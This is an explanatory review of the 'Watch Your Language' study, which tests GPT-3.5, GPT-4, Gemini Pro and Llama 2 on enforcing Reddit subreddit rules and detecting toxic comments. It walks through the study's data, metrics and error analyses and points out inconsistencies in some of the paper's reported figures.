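# "Watch Your Language": Kumar, AbuHashem and Durumeric's study of content moderation with large language models

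## What did the study test, and how?

Content moderation means deciding which posts and comments a website keeps and which it removes. In *Watch Your Language*, Kumar, AbuHashem and Durumeric (2024) tested whether off-the-shelf large language models could do two parts of that work. A large language model is a program, trained on large amounts of text, that writes text in response to a written instruction (the prompt); ChatGPT runs on one. The first task was rule-based moderation, which means deciding whether to remove a comment based on a community's written rules. The study used the rules of 95 communities on the discussion site Reddit. The second task was recognising toxic comments, which are rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough that they are likely to drive someone out of a discussion.

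### Moderation before language models

Reddit has more than a million communities, called subreddits, each with its own topic. The company enforces a content policy across the whole site. According to Reddit's *AB 587 Terms of Service Report* (2023), the users who create and maintain each subreddit set and enforce additional rules for it. These moderators are volunteers, and their rules vary widely. On r/askscience, for example, moderators remove comments that explain a new discovery with high-school science, which most other subreddits would allow.

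A handful of volunteers cannot read everything, so most of them rely on software. On Reddit, they usually use AutoModerator, a bot that removes or flags posts matching lists of words and patterns that moderators set. Jhaver, Birman and colleagues (2019), in *Human-Machine Collaboration for Content Regulation*, served as Reddit moderators for over a year, interviewed 16 moderators and described a heavy reliance on the bot. Keyword filters are crude, but they appeal to small communities. According to *ModSandbox* (2022), moderators like them because they can fit the conditions to their own norms, predict what the filter will do, and explain its mistakes to members.

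Large platforms tend to use trained classifiers instead. Developers train a classifier on thousands of comments that people have labelled, and the program then gives each new comment a score. The best known is Google Jigsaw's Perspective API, which scores toxicity. Classifiers can catch abuse that contains no word on any list, but they need many labelled examples, and a change of policy can mean labelling and training again.

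A third approach, which drew attention in 2023, is to give a language model the comment along with a policy written in ordinary language. OpenAI's *Using GPT‑4 for content moderation* (2023), posted on 15 August, sets out a procedure for this. Policy experts write a guideline and use it to label a small set of examples. GPT-4, then the company's flagship model, is given the guideline and labels the same examples without the experts' answers. Where the labels differ, the experts ask the model for its reasoning, look for ambiguity in the guideline and rewrite it. They repeat the process until they are satisfied. OpenAI promised policy changes in hours instead of months, more consistent labels, and less distress for the people who would otherwise read the worst material. It also warned that the model's judgments could carry biases from training and that humans should keep checking the output.

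Kumar and colleagues cite that post as one reason for the study, but they tested a simpler version of the idea. They gave the model each subreddit's rules as moderators had written them for human readers, and nobody revised the rules in response to the model's mistakes. This is probably closer to what a busy volunteer moderator would do.

### Authors and versions

Deepak Kumar, Yousef AbuHashem and Zakir Durumeric did the work at Stanford University. Kumar was also affiliated with the University of California, San Diego, where he became an assistant professor in July 2024. His UC San Diego biography, *Deepak Kumar, PhD*, lists his fields as computer security, online abuse, harassment and misinformation.

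The authors posted a preprint in September 2023 and a revision in January 2024. The final version came out on 28 May 2024 in the proceedings of ICWSM, an academic conference on the web and social media. Early summaries may leave out parts of the study, because the first preprint did not include the live test (a second rule-based test, on comments collected in late 2023), the test of whether the parent comment helps the model, or the results for Google's Gemini Pro and Meta's Llama 2.

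The authors also released their materials with the revision. The Ecosyste.ms catalogue entry for *llm-content-mod* (2024) lists the comments for each subreddit, the rule text used in the prompts, the toxicity sample and the scripts. Other researchers can use these to run a newer model on the same comments.

### The rule-based test

To score a model, Kumar, AbuHashem and Durumeric needed comments whose moderation outcomes were already known. They took them from *The Internet's Hidden Rules* (Chandrasekharan, Samory and colleagues, 2018). Chandrasekharan's team had logged Reddit's public stream of comments from May 2016 to March 2017 and looked up each comment again 24 hours after it was posted. If a moderator had removed a comment, Reddit now showed "[removed]", but the log still held the original text. Comments that users had deleted themselves showed "[deleted]", so the team could tell the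 two apart. The team excluded replies to removed comments, since moderators often remove everything beneath an offending comment. This left about 2.8 million removed comments from 100 mostly very large subreddits.

Five of those subreddits were no longer on Reddit. For each of the remaining 95, Kumar and colleagues drew a balanced test sample of 500 comments that moderators had removed and 500 from the same period that they had left up.

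They then fetched each subreddit's description and rules from Reddit, dropped the rules that did not apply to comments, and numbered the rest. This left 562 rules, about six per subreddit. The prompt cast the model as a moderation assistant for the named subreddit and supplied the description and the numbered list. After that came a single comment, with a request for five fields in a fixed, machine-readable format:

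- a yes or no on whether the model would remove the comment
- the text of any rules that the comment broke
- the numbers of those rules
- a rating from 1 to 5 of how badly the comment broke them
- an explanation of the decision

The authors compared each yes or no answer with what the moderators had done. The paper's 95 "subreddit-specific LLMs" were all one model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 in its June 2023 release, with 95 different prompts. The model was not trained on any subreddit or given sample decisions to imitate. The authors set its temperature, which controls how much chance affects the choice of each word, to 0 so that the same query would always give the same answer. The full test took about 100,000 queries and five days, and cost $175. The authors ran it only on GPT-3.5 because of cost.

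The labels the study treated as correct answers are imperfect. A "removed" label means that a human moderator or AutoModerator took the comment down, but the log does not record which one did it or why. Chandrasekharan and Gilbert (2019), in *Hybrid Approaches to Detect Comments Violating Macro Norms on Reddit*, a paper about the same collection, say they know nothing more about the violations than that moderators flagged them. The "kept" label is weaker. It means only that nobody had removed the comment within a day, and Chandrasekharan and colleagues point out that moderators never see some comments. If GPT-3.5 flagged a plain insult that every moderator had missed, the test counted the flag as a mistake.

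A deeper problem is that moderators enforce many norms they have never written down, so the rules in the prompt don't fully match the decisions in the data. When Chandrasekharan and colleagues inferred norms from the comments moderators removed, most of the norms they found did not overlap with any formal rule. In some groups of subreddits, for instance, moderators removed comments that only said thank you. A model given only the written rules can't know about such norms. Kumar, AbuHashem and Durumeric also fetched the rules from Reddit about six years after people had posted the comments, and a community can rewrite its rules in that time. The test therefore measures agreement with moderators, and a model could apply the written rules faithfully and still be marked wrong.

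GPT-3.5 also had less context than a moderator has. It received only the comment, without the post, the rest of the thread or any information about the commenter.

### The toxicity test

This part of the study applied one definition of toxicity to every comment instead of local rules. The data came from *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (Kumar, Kelley and colleagues, 2021), an earlier survey by Kumar, Durumeric and researchers at Google and the University of Illinois. It covered 107,620 comments, two thirds from Twitter and the rest from Reddit and the anonymous message board 4chan. Five people rated each comment on a five-step scale (not at all, slightly, moderately, very or extremely toxic). The researchers recruited US residents as raters through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks.

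The survey team used Perspective API scores to choose comments from the three sites rather than sampling at random, because toxic comments are rare and paying people to read thousands of harmless ones is expensive. They took more comments from the score ranges where raters in a pilot had disagreed most, so the collection is harder to judge than ordinary traffic.

*Watch Your Language* combined each comment's five ratings by taking the median, and classed the comment as toxic if the median was "moderately toxic" or higher. A comment therefore counted as toxic if at least three of its five raters found it at least moderately toxic, while a median of "slightly toxic" counted as non-toxic. One tweet in the survey mocked somebody as a weirdo who makes memes all day. Two raters found it very toxic, one moderately, one slightly and one not at all. Its median was "moderately toxic", so it was classed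 as toxic even though two of the five raters scored it below that threshold.

All five raters gave the same rating to only 15% of the comments in the survey. Reducing the five-point scale to two categories removes some of that disagreement, but many verdicts still depend on a single vote, and a model could match all of those only by luck.

The authors drew 5,000 toxic and 5,000 non-toxic comments from the labelled collection. They gave each model Google Jigsaw's definition of toxicity, paraphrased at the start of this section, followed by a comment, and asked for a rating from 1 to 10 with an explanation. Because this test was much smaller, they could include more models: OpenAI's GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Google's Gemini Pro and, as a side case, the mid-sized version of Meta's Llama 2, which people can run on their own hardware.

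To turn a rating into a decision, somebody has to pick a threshold, the score at or above which a comment is flagged. With a threshold of 7, a comment that scores 7 is flagged and one that scores 6 is not. A lower threshold catches more toxic comments but also flags more harmless ones.

### The measures

Both tests end in the same kind of count. Suppose a model goes through 1,000 comments from one subreddit, 500 of which moderators had removed. The numbers here are invented:

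| | Model flags | Model leaves up | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderators removed | 200 | 300 | 500 |
| Moderators kept | 40 | 460 | 500 |
| Total | 240 | 760 | 1,000 |

The false negatives are the 300 comments that moderators removed but the model did not flag, and the false positives are the 40 that the model flagged but moderators left up. All the other figures can be calculated from the four inner cells.

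- Accuracy is the share of all decisions on which model and humans agree: (200 + 460) / 1,000 = 66%.
- Precision is the share of the model's flags that humans agree with: 200 / 240 = 83%.
- Recall is the share of removed comments that the model catches: 200 / 500 = 40%.
- The false-positive rate is the share of acceptable comments that the model flags: 40 / 500 = 8%.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × 0.83 × 0.40 / (0.83 + 0.40) = 0.54. It stays close to the lower of the two, so a model cannot earn a high F1 by being good at only one of them.

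For the toxicity test, read "toxic" for "removed" and "non-toxic" for "kept".

ROC AUC is calculated from scores rather than yes-or-no answers. It is the area under the curve that plots recall against the false-positive rate as the threshold moves from the top of the scale to the bottom. It equals the chance that a random toxic comment gets a higher score than a random non-toxic one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. Its advantage is that it doesn't require choosing a threshold.

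An accuracy of 66% sounds better than it is. A model that never removes anything would score 50% on the same 1,000 comments, because moderators kept 500 of them. A model that removes everything would also score 50%. Its F1 would be 0.67, well above the 0.54 in the example, because its recall would be perfect and half its flags would be right.

Both baselines depend on the even split, and real subreddits are far from evenly split. Where moderators remove one comment in fifty, a model that never removes anything is 98% accurate. Precision also depends on the split. When there are fewer bad comments, false alarms make up a larger share of the comments flagged, even if the model treats each comment exactly as before. Recall and the false-positive rate don't depend on the split, because each is calculated from only one row of the table.

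## How well did GPT-3.5 enforce the rules of 95 subreddits?

On the balanced samples, GPT-3.5 missed most of what moderators had removed, but when it flagged a comment it was usually right. Kumar and colleagues report a median accuracy of 63.7% across the 95 subreddits, where removing nothing would have scored 50%. Median precision was 83% and median recall 39.8%. False negatives made up 86.9% of all the model's errors, but in a few subreddits most errors were false positives. On r/NSFW_GIF, a subreddit for sexual images, 68% of the errors were false positives, often because the model flagged sexual content that the community wants.

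GPT-3.5's accuracy varied a lot between subreddits. It was 81.5% on r/movies, with a precision of 0.95 and a recall of 0.68, and 76.3% on r/OldSchoolCool. It was lowest on r/askscience (38.5%), where the model caught only 11% of removed comments, and r/AskHistorians (41.7%). Experts answer questions on both of these subreddits, and "Watch Your Language" points out that moderating them often takes knowledge from outside the comment. For example, someone who doesn't know physics may not notice that a polite, fluent answer about it is wrong.

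Even a simple written rule can leave a lot out. According to *Decoding the Rule Book* (2025), communities that share a norm such as "Be civil" still differ in what they count as breaking it, and newcomers have to learn this from local practice.

The accuracy reported for r/askscience doesn't fit its precision and recall, though. With 500 removed and 500 kept comments, a recall of 0.11 means the model caught 55 of the removed ones. A precision of 0.87 means it flagged about 63 comments, 8 of them wrongly. It would then have been right about those 55 removed comments and about 492 kept ones, an accuracy of 55%. The same calculation gives 82% for r/movies and 65% for r/IAmA, within about a point of the reported figures. The three figures for r/askscience are consistent only if about two thirds of the sample were removed comments, so either the sample was uneven or one of the figures is wrong.

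This matters for the paper's remark that GPT-3.5 did worse than a coin toss on some subreddits. On an evenly split sample, a model's accuracy can fall below 50% only if most of its flags are wrong, and on r/askscience most were right. We can't check this for r/AskHistorians because the paper gives no precision or recall for it. The 11% recall on r/askscience doesn't depend on the split, so it is a better guide to how little the model helped there.

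### Other prompts and another model

Kumar and colleagues tried two changes to the prompt on r/movies, r/IAmA and r/askscience, where GPT-3.5 had done best, middling and worst, respectively. The first put comment-related rules from the Reddiquette, a site-wide list of good manners that many subreddits informally follow, before each subreddit's own rules. The second added "Let's think step by step", a form of chain-of-thought prompting, which often improves a model's answers by getting it to write out its reasoning. They also gave the original prompt to Gemini Pro. Each cell below lists accuracy, precision, recall and F1, in that order.

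| | r/movies | r/IAmA | r/askscience |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, original prompt | 0.81, 0.95, 0.68, 0.79 | 0.64, 0.84, 0.37, 0.52 | 0.38, 0.87, 0.11, 0.19 |
| GPT-3.5, Reddiquette added | 0.82, 0.92, 0.72, 0.81 | 0.64, 0.82, 0.40, 0.53 | 0.39, 0.95, 0.11, 0.19 |
| GPT-3.5, chain of thought | 0.81, 0.92, 0.70, 0.80 | 0.62, 0.78, 0.38, 0.51 | 0.40, 0.95, 0.11, 0.19 |
| Gemini Pro, original prompt | 0.81, 0.92, 0.70, 0.80 | 0.62, 0.78, 0.38, 0.51 | 0.40, 0.95, 0.11, 0.19 |

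Neither change to the prompt had much effect. "Watch Your Language" describes the rise in precision on r/askscience as meaningful, but GPT-3.5 flagged so few comments there that the rise amounts to a handful of them. Chain-of-thought prompting may not have been tested fairly. The prompt required a fixed format, with the yes or no first and the explanation last, so the model may have given its decision before it wrote any reasoning.

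All twelve Gemini Pro figures are identical to those for GPT-3.5 with chain-of-thought prompting, in both the January 2024 revision and the final paper. "Watch Your Language" takes the similarity between the two models' results as a sign that its findings carry over to other models. Somebody would need to check these figures against the models' actual answers before relying on that claim.

### The errors on r/worldnews

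To find out what kinds of mistakes the model made, two raters read all 244 of its errors on r/worldnews, which has 33 million subscribers. Only three of the subreddit's rules apply to comments, two about personal attacks and hate speech and one about memes. About 80 errors were false positives and about 160 were false negatives. If these were all the errors on the balanced sample, accuracy on r/worldnews was about 76%, well above the median.

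The researchers judged the model correct on 48% of the false positives, or about 39 comments. One of these was a crude insult that moderators had left up although it plainly broke the rule on personal attacks. In most of the other cases, the model had wrongly flagged a comment as an attack, a sweeping generalisation or hate speech. It flagged one comment as hate speech although the writer was mocking somebody else's antisemitism.

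Among the false negatives, 49% were personal or identity attacks, some of them blatant, including one that called another user a moron. Sarcasm accounted for 21%, and insults aimed at a third person for 8%. So the model most often missed the kind of comment that this subreddit's written rules most clearly forbid, and unwritten norms explain only a minority of its misses there.

Kumar, AbuHashem and Durumeric also agreed with the model on 16% of the false negatives, about 26 comments, because they couldn't see why moderators had removed them. This is weaker evidence that the model was right than an insult that moderators left up, because a moderator who had seen the whole thread or knew the user may have had a good reason to remove the comment.

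Accepting all of the authors' verdicts would raise accuracy on r/worldnews from about 76% to about 82%. But they reviewed only the cases where the model and the moderators disagreed, so their review could only raise the score. If the model and the moderators both let an insult through, that still counts as a correct decision.

### The live test

For a more realistic test, Kumar and colleagues collected new comments from 11 November to 18 December 2023 and checked after 24 hours which ones moderators had removed. They then sampled comments from each subreddit so that the share of removed comments matched its actual removal rate, which averaged 2%. They excluded subreddits with too few comments for a reliable estimate, leaving 62 of the 95. The paper compares the two tests using averages, so the balanced figures here differ slightly from the medians above.

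| | Balanced test | Live test |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 43% | 29% |
| Precision | 83% | 6.2% |
| ROC AUC | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Accuracy | 70% | 90% |

Precision collapsed while accuracy rose by 20 points. Both changes follow almost entirely from the rarity of removed comments. In the balanced test, a recall of 43% means 215 of 500 removed comments caught. At 83% precision, those come with about 44 wrong flags among the 500 kept comments, a false-positive rate of 8.8%. Now apply that rate to 10,000 comments of which moderators removed 200, with recall at the live figure of 29%:

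| | Model flags | Model leaves up | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderators removed | 58 | 142 | 200 |
| Moderators kept | 862 | 8,938 | 9,800 |
| Total | 920 | 9,080 | 10,000 |

Precision is 58 / 920, or about 6%, and accuracy is 8,996 / 10,000, or 90%. Both match the paper's measurements. If recall had stayed at 43%, precision would still have been only 9%. Removing nothing would have given 98% accuracy, so the rise to 90% doesn't indicate improvement.

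The calculation is approximate because it applies averages to a single imaginary subreddit, but there is some support for the 8.8%. If "Watch Your Language" calculated ROC AUC from the model's yes-or-no answers, a value of 0.60 with 29% recall implies a false-positive rate of about 9%.

At these rates, a moderator would have to read about 16 flagged comments to find one that the team would have removed, compared with 50 comments chosen at random. The model would still miss 142 of the 200 removed comments. Precision also depends on how often a subreddit's moderators remove comments. They removed 0.2% on r/CFB, a college football community, and 15.7% on r/legaladvice. With the same recall and false-positive rate, precision would be below 1% on r/CFB and about 38% on r/legaladvice.

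The rarity of removed comments can't explain the fall in recall, and Kumar, AbuHashem and Durumeric don't offer a reason. The age gap between the comments and the rules probably isn't the cause. In the balanced test, the rules were years newer than the comments, so GPT-3.5 may have missed some comments because the rule they broke had since been dropped, and may have wrongly flagged others under rules that didn't yet exist. The gap was much smaller in the live test, so recall should have risen if the gap had been the main problem.

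Another possible explanation is how Kumar and colleagues collected the comments. Chandrasekharan and colleagues had excluded replies to removed comments. Kumar and colleagues say they repeated that procedure but don't mention this step. If they skipped it, harmless replies removed along with an offending comment would count as misses. The change from 95 subreddits to 62 may also have contributed. The results for individual subreddits are uncertain because each rests on few removed comments. The live test produced 8,859 errors, which at 90% accuracy suggests about 1,400 comments per subreddit, of which only about 29 would have been removed.

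### Did moderators miss the violations?

Kumar, AbuHashem and Durumeric argue that precision is a poor measure of a live moderation tool, because many flags counted as wrong are violations that moderators never saw. They cite *Crossmod* (2019), a paper about a moderation tool of the same name that Chandrasekharan built with three colleagues. The tool combines many classifiers trained on past moderator decisions. In a simulation of live conversations from two very large subreddits, four moderators reviewed comments that the tool had scored. They said they would have removed 95.3% of the comments it flagged, yet 98.3% of these were still online.

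This result supports part of the argument. If the Crossmod team had scored the tool against actual removals, as the live test did with GPT-3.5, its precision would have been around 2%. Low precision against removals therefore doesn't show whether a tool is good or bad. But nobody asked moderators about GPT-3.5's flags, and the 95.3% covers only Crossmod's flags on two subreddits, judged by four people who looked at each comment because a study had asked them to.

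In a larger study, *Measuring the Prevalence of Anti-Social Behavior in Online Communities*, Park, Seering and Bernstein (2022) estimated how many violations moderators miss. They trained one classifier for each of 97 subreddits on the same 2016–2017 removals. They flagged a comment if at least 80 of the 97 classifiers would have removed it, then had trained crowd workers check a sample of the flagged comments. The workers looked for eight kinds of violation that nearly all large subreddits prohibit, such as personal attacks and bigotry. The study estimated that 4.3% of comments in December 2020 were violations (95% confidence interval 2.5% to 6.3%), and that moderators had removed only about one in ten of them.

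So moderators do miss a great deal. But only about one in five flagged comments was a violation, even though the classifiers were trained on the same collection of removals as Crossmod. Park and colleagues had set a low threshold for flagging to miss almost nothing, and they ignored purely local rules. Their result still shows that we can't assume another tool will match Crossmod's high figure.

Their estimate also gives a rough idea of how much violations that moderators missed could raise GPT-3.5's precision. If 4.3% of the 9,800 kept comments in the example were violations, there would be about 420 of them. If GPT-3.5 had flagged them all, 478 of its 920 flags would have been right, a precision of 52%. If it had caught them at the same 29% rate as removed comments, precision would be about 20%. To reach 95%, more than 8% of kept comments would have to be violations, and the model would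 have to catch all of them. Breaches of local rules would push these figures up, perhaps by a lot on strict subreddits. The hand check on r/worldnews points to a similar range, since counting 48% of the wrong flags as right gives a precision of 51%. The true precision is probably well above 6% and well below 95%.

Moderators may also have read and allowed some of the flagged comments. Samory (2021), in *On Positive Moderation Decisions*, studied 49 subreddits whose public moderation logs record approvals as well as removals. Approved comments were much like removed ones, with more swearing, anger and toxicity than comments no moderator had reviewed. Samory then trained simple word-based classifiers to tell removed comments from unreviewed ones, and they were 74% accurate. Their accuracy fell to 58% when they had to tell removed comments from approved ones, and they would have removed more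 than half of the comments moderators had approved.

These communities had chosen to publish their logs, so their moderators may be unusually tolerant. Still, the finding weakens the assumption that moderators overlooked the nasty comments that stayed online. It also suggests that the balanced test was easier than real moderation, because most of the comments in it that had been left up had probably never needed a decision.

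### Classifiers trained on removals

Kumar and colleagues concede that GPT-3.5 did worse than existing tools, and compare its 64% accuracy with 86% for *Crossmod*. But the two figures measure different things, since the 86% is agreement with four moderators judging comments from two subreddits, while the 64% is agreement with moderators' recorded decisions in 95 subreddits.

Park and colleagues trained classifiers on the same removals and tuned them on balanced samples, which makes them a fairer comparison. Their average F1 was 0.72, against a median of 0.53 for GPT-3.5. The classifiers were small neural networks, far simpler than a large language model, but each had learned from what moderators on one subreddit removed, including things no written rule mentions. The collection held at least 5,000 removed comments for every subreddit. GPT-3.5 had only a description and about six rules, which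 even a new community with no past decisions can supply.

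## Did language models detect toxic comments better than the existing classifier?

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were better than Perspective API at telling toxic comments from harmless ones, though the difference was smaller than it looks from the headline scores. Kumar, AbuHashem and Durumeric gave each system the same 10,000 comments, half of which human raters had judged toxic.

Perspective is a free web service that Google's subsidiary Jigsaw launched in 2017. Websites and researchers send it text, and it returns scores between 0 and 1 for toxicity and narrower attributes such as severe toxicity, insult and threat. The toxicity score estimates how likely readers are to find the text toxic. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that Perspective handled 500 million requests a day at its peak and that publishers such as the New York Times used it in their comment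 systems.

The table shows Perspective's results at a threshold of 0.5 and each language model's results at one setting. The last two columns show approximate counts calculated from precision and recall, out of 5,000 toxic and 5,000 harmless comments.

| | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 | Toxic, missed | Harmless, flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 1,950 | 1,440 |
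| GPT-3 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 1,350 | 1,490 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.75 | 950 | 1,740 |
| GPT-4 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.75 | 1,100 | 1,590 |
| Gemini Pro | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.86 | 0.74 | 700 | 2,420 |

GPT-3.5 caught about 1,000 more toxic comments than Perspective and wrongly flagged about 300 more harmless ones. With 10,000 comments, its seven-point lead in accuracy is far too large to be due to chance. But GPT-3.5 flagged 35% of the harmless comments at this setting. That rate would be lower on ordinary traffic, which is easier to judge than this sample. Where toxic comments are rare, though, most flagged comments would be harmless even at a much lower rate.

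### The thresholds

Perspective's F1 of 0.64 is lower than the 0.67 it would have scored on a balanced sample with a threshold of 0, which flags every comment. Kumar and colleagues tested its toxicity score only at thresholds of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. For GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Gemini Pro, they calculated results at every threshold from 2 to 10 and used one of the best in the comparison. (They list GPT-3.5's threshold as 7, but its figures match those for 6 in their full list.) This unequal search is a bigger problem than choosing thresholds on the test comments themselves, which gives little unfair advantage when there are 10,000 of them.

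The gap is smaller in ROC AUC, which doesn't depend on a threshold. Perspective's toxicity score reached 0.74 and its severe-toxicity score 0.76, compared with 0.77 for Gemini Pro, 0.80 for GPT-3.5 and 0.81 for GPT-4. If the scores of toxic and harmless comments follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.76 corresponds to an accuracy of about 69% at the best threshold, and an AUC of 0.81 to about 73%. This assumption is crude, but it reproduces the accuracies of all three language models to within about a point. On this estimate, GPT-4's lead over Perspective in accuracy shrinks from seven points to four, and Gemini Pro's shrinks to about one.

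GPT-4's lead over Perspective was clearest at strict settings, which matter most to a site that removes comments without human review. When GPT-4 flagged only the comments it rated 10, its precision was 0.94 and its recall 0.25, so it caught about 1,250 toxic comments with 80 false alarms. Perspective's toxicity score at 0.9 had a similar precision, 0.92, but a recall of only 0.05, or about 250 comments. Its severe-toxicity score at 0.5 had a precision of 0.96 and a recall of 0.02. A lower threshold might have helped the severe-toxicity score a lot, since it had the higher AUC of the two, but it couldn't have made the toxicity score match GPT-4, because that score's precision was already lower.

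### The choice of comments

The sample probably put Perspective at a disadvantage, because its comments came from a 2021 survey that selected them by their Perspective scores. Half of the survey's comments scored between 0.5 and 0.8, and only 15% scored below 0.3. Most comments on an ordinary website are harmless and easy to classify, and Perspective is counted as correct when it scores them low, but the survey left most of these out. Kumar and colleagues therefore called it "misleading" in 2021 to calculate accuracy, precision or recall across the whole collection, and reported Perspective's accuracy separately for each range of scores. Drawing equal numbers of toxic and harmless comments from the collection doesn't remove the problem.

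Perspective also seems to have changed between the two studies. When the survey team chose the comments, 65% of them scored at least 0.5. In the later test, only about 45% did, judging by the precision and recall, even though the balanced sample contained a larger share of toxic comments. The most likely explanation is that Jigsaw had retrained the classifier in between, making a threshold of 0.5 stricter. Hartmann and colleagues describe a similar shift in RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of text openings for testing whether language models produce toxic text. The number of prompts labelled toxic fell by 49% when researchers rescored them with a later version of Perspective.

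Tests on other comments suggest that Perspective's results depend heavily on the sample. *Identifying Constructive Conflict in Online Discussions through Controversial yet Toxicity Resilient Posts* (2025) reports an AUC of 0.87 for Perspective on 350 comments that two people had labelled using Jigsaw's definition of toxicity. But when Atil, Sureddy and Passonneau (2025) tested it in *Something Just Like TRuST* on 982 texts, 47% of them toxic, its accuracy was only 50%. They had chosen its threshold of 0.20 using separate examples, so an unsuitable default threshold can't explain the low accuracy. The language models they tested were between 70% and 78% accurate.

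The choice can be less clear where toxic posts are a small minority. *Shut Up and Let Me Enjoy My Otome* (2026), a study of fan communities for romance video games, compared Perspective with GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model. In one comparison, GPT-4o had a precision of 0.88 and a recall of 0.40, against 0.37 and 0.58 for Perspective. In another, GPT-4o caught 10% of toxic posts and Perspective caught 39%, which left GPT-4o with the lower F1. A site that wants few false alarms would still prefer GPT-4o, but one that wants a person to check anything suspicious might prefer Perspective.

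### Prompts, severity ratings and Llama 2

All these results depend on telling the model what "toxic" means. When Kumar and colleagues removed the definition from the prompt, GPT-3.5's recall on a subsample of 1,000 comments fell from 0.84 to 0.13, while its precision rose from 0.69 to 0.85. Part of this change could come from lower ratings overall, which a lower threshold would correct. But with the definition, GPT-3.5 had a recall of 0.34 at a precision of 0.88 on the full sample, both higher than without it, so the definition seems to have improved the model's judgment as well. Asking the model to think step by step made almost no difference, but the required format put the rating before the explanation, as in the rule-based test.

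The ratings also partly reflected how severe the toxicity was. Their correlation with the raters' median scores was 0.60 for GPT-3.5, 0.61 for GPT-4 and 0.50 for Gemini Pro, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. Perspective's correlation in the 2021 survey was 0.39, but that covered the whole collection, so the figures aren't directly comparable.

Llama 2 did much worse. Kumar, AbuHashem and Durumeric used the version with 13 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Of its answers, 56% contained no data in the required format and another 12% contained malformed data, so a program could read only 32%. (The paper's counts of readable answers add up to 3,767, which would be 38%.) On the readable answers, its accuracy was 63%, below Perspective's 66% on the full sample, and its best F1 was 0.68, barely above the score for flagging every comment.

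Price was another advantage for Perspective. Rating the 10,000 comments cost $50 with GPT-3.5 and $154 with GPT-4.

### GPT-4's errors

Two raters read 200 of GPT-4's mistakes, 100 false positives and 100 false negatives. In 34 of the false positives, the model had reacted to offensive words or slurs that the writer used harmlessly, such as a slur in a neutral remark about somebody's shorts. Perspective has the same weakness: in the 2021 survey, it gave a score of 0.83 to a compliment that contained a swear word, though none of the five raters had found the comment at all toxic. GPT-4 also mistook criticism of people outside the conversation for harassment, as when a sports fan called a coach foolish.

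Of GPT-4's false negatives, 45 were attacks that it missed mostly because they were implicit. For example, a comment that hunger and illiteracy exist "only in Nigeria" insults nobody directly, but raters found it toxic. Another 23 were sarcastic or humorous, and 22 stated opinions, sometimes as questions.

The researchers agreed with GPT-4 rather than the survey's raters on 28 of the 100 false positives they reviewed. If that share holds for all of GPT-4's roughly 1,590 false positives, about 450 were arguably correct, and counting them as correct would raise its accuracy from 73% to almost 78%. The researchers recorded no similar category for false negatives. As on r/worldnews, they reviewed only cases where GPT-4 had been marked wrong, so the review could only raise its measured accuracy.

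### Have models reached a plateau?

GPT-4 is far larger than GPT-3 but was only two points more accurate. Kumar, AbuHashem and Durumeric suggest that performance may have plateaued, meaning that larger models might not get much better at detecting toxicity. The comparison is weak evidence about the effect of size, because the four models differ in much more than size and the paper takes GPT-4's size from a news report.

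Even if the plateau is real, it could come from the labels rather than the models. Suppose 60% of people would call a certain comment toxic. A panel of five people chosen at random would label it toxic by majority vote only 68% of the time. A model that always matched the majority view of the public would call the comment toxic and be marked wrong the other 32% of the time. For a comment that 80% of people find toxic, it would be marked wrong only 6% of the time.

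Raters disagreed about many comments in the collection. In the survey's pilot, agreement was only 65% to 68% for comments with Perspective scores between 0.5 and 0.8, the range that supplied half of the collection. In another pilot, Kumar and colleagues collected ten ratings per comment. After five ratings, the average for 22% of comments was still more than 10% away from the ten-rater result. This disagreement puts the highest achievable accuracy well below 100%, though neither paper shows that it is as low as 73%. Somebody could estimate the limit from the individual ratings, which are public.

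The hand-checked errors suggest that bad labels explain only some of GPT-4's mistakes. The roughly 450 false positives that the researchers would have excused make up about a sixth of all its errors. Many of the rest, such as mistaking a friendly use of a slur for abuse, look like failures of the model.

In *From Fallback to Frontline*, Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026) used more reliable labels. They took 120 comments, each rated by at least 50 women, 50 men and 50 non-binary people, and asked models what percentage of each group would find each comment toxic. For women's judgments, a single answer from a model was about as close to the true figure as the average of three to five people's own ratings. It would be hard to show any improvement beyond that point with a test that relies on five raters. With the more reliable labels, differences between models were large. Bigger models generally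 did better, though some mid-sized ones beat larger ones from other companies, and letting models reason before answering often made their estimates worse. Predicting other people's opinions is a different task from rating a comment, but the results suggest that noisy labels can hide real progress.

Newer models have improved unevenly on conventional tests. Atil and colleagues found accuracies of 75% for GPT-4o, 77% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 78% for o4-mini, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length. RoBERTa, a much smaller and older language model that they trained on labelled examples, reached 79%. Unreliable labels may explain why such different systems scored so similarly. Agreement among the annotators was 0.56, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

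*SMARTER* (2025) found more room for improvement on harder tasks, in which models sorted comments into several categories of hateful and harmless speech. The scores are F1 scores, averaged over the categories and then over repeated runs.

| | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5-chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| HateXplain (normal, offensive, hate) | 0.29 | 0.52 | 0.62 |
| Latent Hate (none, explicit, implicit) | 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
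| Implicit Hate (six kinds) | 0.15 | 0.38 | 0.40 |

GPT-4o-mini is a small model and did little better than guessing, if at all, so the jump from it to GPT-4.1 is due more to GPT-4o-mini's weakness than to progress since 2023. GPT-5-chat clearly improved on GPT-4.1 on only one of the three sets.

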